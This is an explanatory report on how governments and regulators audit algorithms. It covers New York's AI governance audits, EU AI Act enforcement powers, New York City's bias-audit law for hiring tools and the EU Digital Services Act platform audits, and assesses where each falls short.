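The audit offices differ on how much technical skill auditors need. Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian office's innovation lab, argues that auditors do not necessarily need highly specialised knowledge if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. The NAO wants auditors to understand common programming languages and cloud computing. Both positions are reasonable because the skills needed depend on the question. An auditor needs no programming skills to find that six organisations did not know who had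 access to their data, but would need some to rebuild a model.

### New York's audits of AI governance

Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, has mostly audited the rules that public bodies set for their use of AI. In April 2025 he reported on the four state bodies responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport, which were using AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls (Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025)). The auditors judged the state's central guidance and oversight inadequate, and found that only the motor vehicles department had a policy for reviewing its AI. They made seven recommendations (*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025)).

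DiNapoli's reviews of New York City show how slowly a government may act on an auditor's advice. In 2023, the auditors found that city agencies had to report some uses of AI each year but had no rules for using it. They made three recommendations, including adopting a common framework. Their follow-up review found that the city had only partly carried out each one as of April 2026 (Smart Cities Dive). The city had set up a steering committee and begun developing a process for assessing risks, but it still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

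City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that agencies could choose whether to have their tools assessed, and that the public had no formal way to raise concerns. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The city also has to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate agencies' tools and create a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond funding for six positions.

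Such an audit can uncover a weakness across a whole government, but it does not show whether any tool is making bad decisions, which requires examining the tool itself. Auditors for New York City's comptroller, who is separate from the state comptroller, examined a city website that includes an AI chatbot and concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information (the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*). DiNapoli's office has also audited how the city enforces its law on hiring tools.

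### Powers under the EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to select job applicants, decide who gets public benefits, or help the police assess suspects. Most suppliers will judge for themselves whether their systems comply, although independent certifiers will check some products before sale. The Act therefore relies heavily on national market surveillance authorities, which check products once they are on the market.

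A market surveillance authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data its developers used to train and test it. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. EU product law also allows authorities to inspect without warning and obtain samples under a false identity, so an authority could presumably sign up for a hiring tool as an ordinary customer.

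If the authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it can order the company to correct it or take it off the market, normally within 15 working days. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The maximum for using a banned kind of AI is €35 million or 7%. A company that gives an authority misleading information risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. Each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

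The Act gives a different role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. They can obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep, if they need them for their work. If they cannot tell from the documents whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. An equality body investigating a rejected applicant's complaint could therefore get a matched-pair test of the tool, even if it had no technical staff.

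Much of this has not yet taken effect, because in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from that August.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as inferring workers' emotions, with some exceptions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on fines; deadline for countries to name their authorities |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, benefits and policing |
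| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, an authority that asks a hiring-tool supplier for the Act's technical documentation may find that it hasn't been written yet. In the meantime, regulators have to rely mainly on older data protection and discrimination laws. The last date matters most for the kinds of algorithm that the Dutch court audits, because an agency may be able to keep using an old system for years before the new duties apply to it.

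### Too few auditors and incomplete lists

State auditors can examine only a small share of the systems in use. In 2024, the Dutch Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations and counted 433 AI systems that they were using or had tried out, including 120 in regular use (DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024)). At three a year, the court would need 40 years to examine those 120, even if agencies added no more. It can concentrate on the riskiest, as it did in 2022, but only if it knows which they are. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the 433, and only 5% were in its public register of algorithms.

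New York State's first AI inventory also looks far from complete. Only 13 of about 100 agencies reported any AI that directly affected the public, listing 19 systems, and the state's technology office did not independently check what they reported. In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, Zou (2026) found that several known systems were missing, including facial recognition software that the motor vehicles department has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The state police did not appear in the inventory. Some of the gaps may be deliberate, because agencies can ask to keep a system off the public list for safety or privacy reasons, and others may come from an unclear definition of AI. The Comptroller had predicted in 2025 that the inventory would miss some uses.

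California reported that none of its agencies had used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversies over several programmes. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to register many of their high-risk systems, but police and migration authorities will register theirs in a section of the register that the public cannot see.

Regulators can discover systems that are missing from every list through complaints, but people can complain only if they know or suspect that something went wrong. The ICO found that candidates rarely knew that recruitment companies had gathered their details from social media and job sites to build databases. Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, and they cannot see a disparity from a single decision.

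### Arriving after the harm

People may wait years for a regulator to act, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2012 the tax authority sent Chermaine Leysner a letter demanding that she repay childcare allowance going back to 2008. The authority penalised tens of thousands of people like her, often on mere suspicion of fraud. The public learned only in 2019 that it had used a self-learning algorithm to pick out suspects (Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022)). The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, more than nine years after Leysner's letter.

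The Court of Audit drew up its requirements for algorithms in the same year as the fine. Earlier checks against these requirements might have exposed some of the tax authority's failings, but would not necessarily have stopped officials from treating suspicion as proof. In July 2024, the data protection authority was still warning that government agencies were widely using ill-considered, discriminatory algorithms (DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

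## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring tools?

New York City tried to catch discriminatory hiring software without waiting for rejected applicants to complain. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring software to have an independent auditor test it every year and to publish a summary of the results. Researchers have found few summaries, and many reveal little about how a tool treats real applicants. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations among companies where the city agency that enforces the law had found only one.

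### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces it. The department revised its draft rules after each of two public hearings and began enforcement on 5 July 2023, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

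The law covers "automated employment decision tools" that help decide whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for an employer that uses one. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell applicants in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

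The notice must explain how applicants can request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. Someone who distrusts the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants has complied once it has published that figure and sent its notices. The City of New York (2025) lists this as a limitation of the law. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but a separate body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the local ones. The audits also leave out age, disability and pregnancy, and they don't have to test whether people with high scores do the job well.

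Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. A single violation that lasted a year would cost an employer at most $547,500, and discrimination claims can cost much more. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to software that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department interprets this narrowly in its rules. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached another way.

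Suppose two employers license the same CV-scoring software. The first gives the score 45% of the weight in its decisions, interviews 40% and references 15%. The second gives the score and the interviews 40% each and references 20%. Only the first employer needs an audit, because the second gives the score no more weight than the interviews. Few recruiters use such percentages, so in practice an employer has to judge for itself how much it relies on the score, and it has an obvious reason to say that the score is only one consideration among several.

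Applicants and researchers cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's view that it is exempt. Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool, according to Gerchick and colleagues.

The law also puts its duties on employers, although most rent their tools from vendors. New York can regulate businesses that hire people in the city, but it has less power over a software company based elsewhere. The employer and its auditor usually can't examine the vendor's system or training data themselves. Auditors told Groves and colleagues they had serious trouble getting the data they needed.

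### The search for the audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits and notices as if they were job seekers. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The results do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and withheld it because it disliked the results. A missing notice is even harder to interpret, because employers may lawfully notify applicants by email or post.

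Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had clearly complied but not those that had broken the law, because they could not tell which of the remaining employers the law covered.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 until early November 2024, and spent hundreds of hours. The city keeps no public register of the audits, so they looked through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' own websites. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could still see the old results. The researchers collected 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits in total because one report can cover several tools or jobs.

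They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software would fall outside the law, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law. But it is large enough to suggest that many employers have interpreted the law loosely to exempt themselves.

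Employers did not reliably repeat their audits either. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, and a few may not yet have been due for a new audit.

### What the published audits contained

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
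| Sex or race unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| No indication of which job the tool was for | 62% of audits |
| Based on records of real applicants | 75% of reports |
| Based on test data | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

The first figure broadly agrees with what the students found, although the two seem to conflict. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study's reports were above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But each audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 20, and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is about 56%. This is consistent with about half of the audits having at least one ratio below the threshold, even though most ratios were above it.

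The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues grouped the ratios into sets, such as all the ratios by race for one tool, and 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, the tool favoured a white group over a non-white group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The rest showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance, since many of the groups were small, but a regulator should still have looked into the low ratios first.

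The published ratios may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Employers choose whether to treat their software as covered by the law, and an employer that expects a bad result has good reason to decide that it isn't. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and the law does not protect the employer from such a claim. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' freedom to choose may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

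Missing data also makes the results uncertain, because several audits left out far more applicants, whose sex or race was unknown, than they included. Depending on the missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the researchers' most extreme case, and 28% under their milder assumption.

The rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and auditors often left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders for this reason. The 2% threshold makes sense for an employer with 500 applicants, where 2% is 10 people. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, though, it could exclude a group of 1,900, which is enough people to calculate a fairly precise ratio. A minimum number of people would be a better test than a percentage.

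Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the ratio. Under the city's rules no ratio can be above 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that was, mostly because auditors differed over which groups to consider when finding the highest rate.

### Audits that did not test the tool in use

In some audits, the figures had no connection with the tool. An auditor may use test data if the employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant result. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had invented applicants and given them random scores. About half of each group will then score above the median, so if the groups are large, the impact ratios will be close to 1 even if the tool itself rejects every woman.

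Genuine scores could be misleading too. When a tool gives scores rather than decisions, the rules require auditors to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Employers are usually more selective. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, it selects 14% of the men and 6% of the women. That is a ratio of 0.43, which the audit would not show.

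Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a large employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the tool selects half of each. A small employer has 100 of each and uses stricter settings, so the tool selects 50 men and 25 women. The small employer's own ratio is 0.50, but it can post the pooled ratio of 0.95 on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an audit, if any, came from the employer that posted it.

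The researchers also found identical results in reports from different employers. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to draw on the same underlying analyses. Pooling data across employers could explain this and would be legal, but the reports did not make clear whether this had happened. All the duplicates they noticed came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, which had produced about a fifth of the reports.

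### Two checks of the same 32 companies

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find employers that broke the law. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites the public to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But an employer that ignores the law may not send applicants notices either, so they are unlikely to know they have anything to report.

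In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then headed the department, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for this law, and that it was taking an "education-first approach".

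In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's enforcement over the two years to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective". They tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general phone line, with questions about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

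Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news article, reports two genuine complaints in the period. Given the results of the test calls, that number is not evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DiNapoli's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department had not used its formal workbook for these reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both.

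The 17 cases are only potential violations because DiNapoli's office does not decide whether a company has broken the law. Some may be matters of judgement, such as whether an auditor was independent enough. Even so, it is hard to attribute the gap between one and 17 to judgement when the department had not followed its own procedure.

The 32 companies had also at least tried to comply with the law. The department relied on outside researchers to find them. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the campaigning organisation where Gerchick works, had compiled lists of companies that had published audits, and the department took the 32 from those lists. The review did not cover the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

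Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to look for violations. DiNapoli's auditors concluded that the department could look for them but rarely did. In its reply, the department blamed a shortage of resources, which suggests that it did not think the law prevented it from looking.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and training, and more technical help with reviewing audits, and said it would monitor whether employers repeated their audits each year. But it maintained that there was no evidence of widespread violations, and it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations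 the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some. Without that work, the department is unlikely to discover whether violations are widespread.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, the auditor that produced the duplicated results, so they have an interest in the matter. But their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

### What the city has done since

The New York City Council has not yet closed the gaps in the law. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. The study does not cover private employers. The city must report within three months of completing the study, but has no deadline for completing it.

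In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would run an online complaints portal, publish advice for consumers and recommend cases for enforcement, but it could not fine anyone itself. It would make complaining easier for people who already suspect that software rejected them. Unless it also looked for employers without audits, it would miss the ones nobody complains about, as the 311 line does.

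The department now has more money and a more combative leader. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over around the start of 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the Council in May that the department had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, its highest number ever. In the same testimony, he listed settlements and legal action over delivery workers' pay, work schedules, junk fees and exploitation by employment agencies, but did not mention any case under Local Law 144.

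That may change. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine planned to regulate AI largely by enforcing existing city laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, names algorithmic decisions among the department's main targets and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It also notes that the department has a new research and analytics division, which makes a shortage of resources a weaker reason to wait for complaints.

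### Public data and false assurance

Supporters of the law can point out that it was a first attempt. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. Before it, companies seldom disclosed how their hiring software treated different groups. Now more than 100 audits are public, and Gerchick and colleagues have combined their results in a dataset that anyone can use. They could find faults in the audits only because the law made employers publish something.

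The notices may be more useful to applicants than the statistics. NYU Tandon's *NYC aims to be first to rein in AI hiring tools*, written when the law was still a bill, reported that Julia Stoyanovich, director of the university's Center for Responsible AI, most valued the bill's disclosure requirements, which would let people know that a computer was assessing them. The students' search suggests that few applicants have benefited from the notices so far, although it could not count those sent by email or post.

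The main criticism of the law is that it makes untested tools look safe. The law has never required proof that hiring software is free of bias, but early descriptions said it did. The same NYU Tandon article described the bill as banning hiring tools unless a yearly audit could show that they would not discriminate, and news reports in 2023 said companies would need such proof.

Vendors and auditors have encouraged the same belief. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and displayed all its results in green, meaning "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which the sex or race of most applicants was missing. The researchers found no published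 audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

Both sides have a point, but about different readers. A researcher with the full set of audits can see what is missing and learn from it. An applicant who finds a single report marked "passed" may trust the tool more than the evidence supports, and could have been better off with no report. The data also can't show whether hiring has become fairer, which is what matters most to applicants. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

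A pass mark on its own could make matters worse. If the city banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8, employers would have more reason to claim an exemption, pool their data with a larger company's or ask for an audit on invented applicants. Some tools would also fail by chance because the groups being compared were small. Before setting a pass mark, the city would need to require auditors to use the employer's own applicants and real cut-off score.

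Gerchick and colleagues offer ten recommendations for future laws, including better access for auditors and more detail about missing data. Two of the most practical are that employers should register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator should publish all the audits in one place. Researchers would then not have to search for the audits, but an employer that considered itself exempt would still file nothing. A legislature could address this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file an audit or explain why it does not need one. An inspector could then check some of the explanations by asking to watch how recruiters use the tool's score.

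## What have the European Union's compulsory platform audits shown?

The European Union requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year, publish the auditor's report and respond to its recommendations. Auditors have found many lapses in routine duties, such as telling people what happened to the posts they reported. They have done much less to test the algorithms that choose what people see. Some declined to judge how platforms handle serious risks, because the European Commission was already investigating.

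### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires audits of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include social networks, online shops, pornography sites and Wikipedia. The Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services are covered and enforces the Act against them, so a platform cannot declare itself exempt as a New York employer can.

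An auditor has to check whether a platform meets dozens of duties, including duties to handle reports of illegal content, explain its recommendations, label advertisements and protect children. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require a platform to assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to public debate, and to take measures to reduce them.

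The platform chooses and pays the auditor and must give it access to all relevant data and premises. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the independence rules. An audit firm:

- must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards;
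- cannot do these audits for the same platform for more than 10 years in a row;
- cannot accept a fee that depends on the result.

The platform itself has to check that the firm meets these conditions. A firm that audits the platform's accounts can also do this audit. The fee cannot depend on the audit's result, but the platform can hire a different firm the following year, so the result might affect whether the auditor is hired again. Researchers have measured that kind of pressure in other fields.

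For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines:

- positive, if the platform complied;
- positive with comments, if it complied but the auditor has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks or suggests improvements;
- negative, if it did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer of opinion and has to explain why. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative. A platform that breaks one rule can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that breaks most of them.

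If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out. It can refuse to carry them out if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken. The platform must publish its audit within three months of receiving it, according to the copy of the Act on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website.

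### What counts as evidence

Under the Commission's regulation, evidence is any information that auditors use to support their findings, including documents, databases, interviews and tests. It must be relevant, sufficient and reliable. Auditors need "reasonable" assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence.

Suppose a platform says it answers complaints within 72 hours. An auditor could read the policy, check the software that reminds staff of deadlines, time the replies to a sample of real complaints, or send in complaints and wait. Only timing the replies shows how long people wait. The regulation always requires auditors to test internal controls, such as the reminder software, and to analyse information about each duty. They need to test the platform's algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary.

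The platform also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that auditors adopted the platforms' reading of the law. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, copied the Act's wording and added Facebook's own definition, under which "frequently" means at least seven violations in a year. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

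Holznagel thinks nobody can check compliance with a law without deciding what it requires. If auditors did decide, two audit firms might interpret the same word differently and give platforms inconsistent verdicts. Holznagel accepts this inconsistency as part of how the Act is meant to work. The reports did make Facebook's definition public, so anyone can now dispute it.

### The first round

The first 19 services were due to publish their audit reports in November 2024 (Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024)). The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG had done 17 of the 19 audits. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion.

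The auditors were much more lenient about the risk duties. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedure, namely whether a platform had documented how it assessed risks and had matched each risk to a safeguard. They generally did not ask whether it had found the right risks or whether the safeguards worked. The Commission's regulation, however, requires auditors to assess whether the platform identified its risks appropriately, and to compare how it dealt with them before and after it introduced a safeguard.

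The Act also requires a platform to assess risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do these assessments. They did not name any feature that should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what "critical" means. Albert acknowledges that auditors had no settled benchmarks in the first year.

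Auditors also declined to vouch for the algorithms themselves. EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code, and found that the main factors behind its recommendations matched what YouTube tells users. But EY's report stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. Holznagel calls these disclaimers a white flag. The YouTube audit supports the company's description of the main factors, but does not show whether the system promotes harmful videos.

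### How auditors checked three rules about algorithms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and compared how auditors had checked three rules that depend on what an algorithm does. The first requires platforms to let users change how posts are chosen for them. The second bans showing minors advertisements based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. The third bans showing anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions.

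| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok made during the year |
| No profiled advertisements for minors | Reported checking how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Left TikTok's methods of determining age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
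| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made someone else responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether TikTok's system blocked advertisements containing banned keywords |

The clearest technical tests were EY's comparison of YouTube's recommendations and KPMG's test of TikTok's keyword filter. EY's check of how YouTube identifies minors may have been technical too, but readers cannot judge it without knowing the method. On Facebook and Instagram, EY looked at the settings screen, the stated ages and the contracts. Its reports on the two services were nearly identical, although their users behave differently.

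Even the technical tests leave gaps. A keyword filter can block an advertisement that mentions an illness, but an advertiser may still reach people with that illness by targeting the pages they tend to read. EY could confirm that Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but Holznagel points out that campaigners had complained that the apps did not keep users' choice of that feed. EY's report did not mention this problem, which an auditor might have found by changing the setting, then closing and reopening the app.

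Solarova and colleagues observe that KPMG, which was frank about its limits, gave TikTok worse results, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on claims that EY had not backed with figures. If that pattern continued, platforms would have a reason to prefer auditors who admit less.

The researchers recommend tests with simulated users. In their example, an auditor creates one set of accounts for people aged 14 to 17 and another for people aged 18 to 25, gives both the same interests, and has them watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor then counts the advertisements that match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer of these than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors. That conclusion is safe only if the test includes enough accounts to detect a difference. The auditor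 should also compare the minors' advertisements with those shown to an account with no known interests.

Such tests would not depend on the platform's own account of its algorithm, which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. But simulated users do not behave exactly like real people, and other researchers have had trouble repeating the results of such studies. The tests also cannot show whether a platform has enough moderators or keeps proper records, so Solarova and colleagues want them to supplement ordinary audits, not replace them.

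Solarova and colleagues have a stake in the method because they develop it. They also read only the public versions of the four reports. The confidential annexes may describe further tests, but the public cannot take any such tests into account.

### Why auditors withheld conclusions

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued disclaimers on the risk duties, meaning that they reached no conclusion. The Commission was investigating all four platforms. The disclaimers also covered other duties. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY reached no conclusion about Facebook, including rules on handling complaints, manipulative design and the protection of minors.

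EY said it could not gather enough evidence to form an opinion, because the Commission's investigation might turn up significant evidence against Facebook that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suggests that auditors also withheld them because they feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

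Holznagel considers the disclaimers illegitimate. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and has no exception for matters under investigation. Confidentiality might justify removing details from the published version, but not skipping the assessment. A platform's refusal to cooperate might justify a disclaimer, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors also had not argued that Facebook was protecting itself from self-incrimination.

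The auditors' best legal argument is that the Act lets them report that they could not reach an opinion, provided they explain why. The dispute is over whether an investigation is a good enough reason. Auditors never see all the evidence, and the regulation requires high confidence rather than certainty. It also requires auditors who have reasonable doubts to adapt their methods to get the evidence they need. Holznagel argues that the opening of an investigation should itself raise such doubts, so auditors should have tested Facebook more thoroughly instead of stopping. This reading is more convincing, although an auditor who fears being sued may still prefer not to give an opinion.

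As a result, the public gets the least information about the platforms that most concern the Commission. Investigations and appeals can take years, and auditors could withhold their conclusions throughout.

### How X changed its auditor

One auditor, FTI Consulting, did reach conclusions during an investigation. FTI, which does not follow the European Contact Group's advice, was the first auditor of X, formerly Twitter. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its risk duties. Of the 19 auditors' reports in the first round, only FTI's contained negative conclusions on the risk duties.

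FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks on its service. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but did not produce the document. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard and not considering whether leaving the posts up created risks. FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had met its duty to keep records of risk assessments, because it could not verify that X had created or kept the documents.

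These are still mostly criticisms of procedure. FTI did not measure how many people saw harmful posts. Holznagel acknowledges that X may have got worse results partly because it complied less than other platforms. But FTI's report gave readers specific faults to follow up.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, it replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's report (X, 2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO followed the group's advice and withheld its conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating.

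X was entitled to change auditors. Albert notes that some other EU rules require companies to do so periodically to protect the auditor's independence. Albert infers that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgment, which is plausible but unproven. AliExpress also changed auditors that year, but its first auditor, KPMG, had already withheld conclusions on the risk duties, so a change does not always follow harsh findings. FTI later gave Pornhub a negative conclusion on protecting minors two years running, so a critical auditor does not always lose the client. Whatever X's motive, its second report gives readers less information about its risks than the first.

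### The second and third rounds

Companies published the second round of reports in late November and early December 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 of them with the first round. The online shop Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published a report by December.

| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
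|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as steady improvement, but it performs these audits itself and so has an interest in presenting them as effective. Its comparison also includes four services that had not been audited before. More importantly, the percentages in each column add up to 100, so they leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor gives a platform 80 positive conclusions, 10 positive with comments and 10 negative. The next year, a new auditor repeats the 90 favourable conclusions and reaches none on the other 10 duties. The positive share rises from 80% to 89% and the negative share falls to zero, even if the platform has changed nothing.

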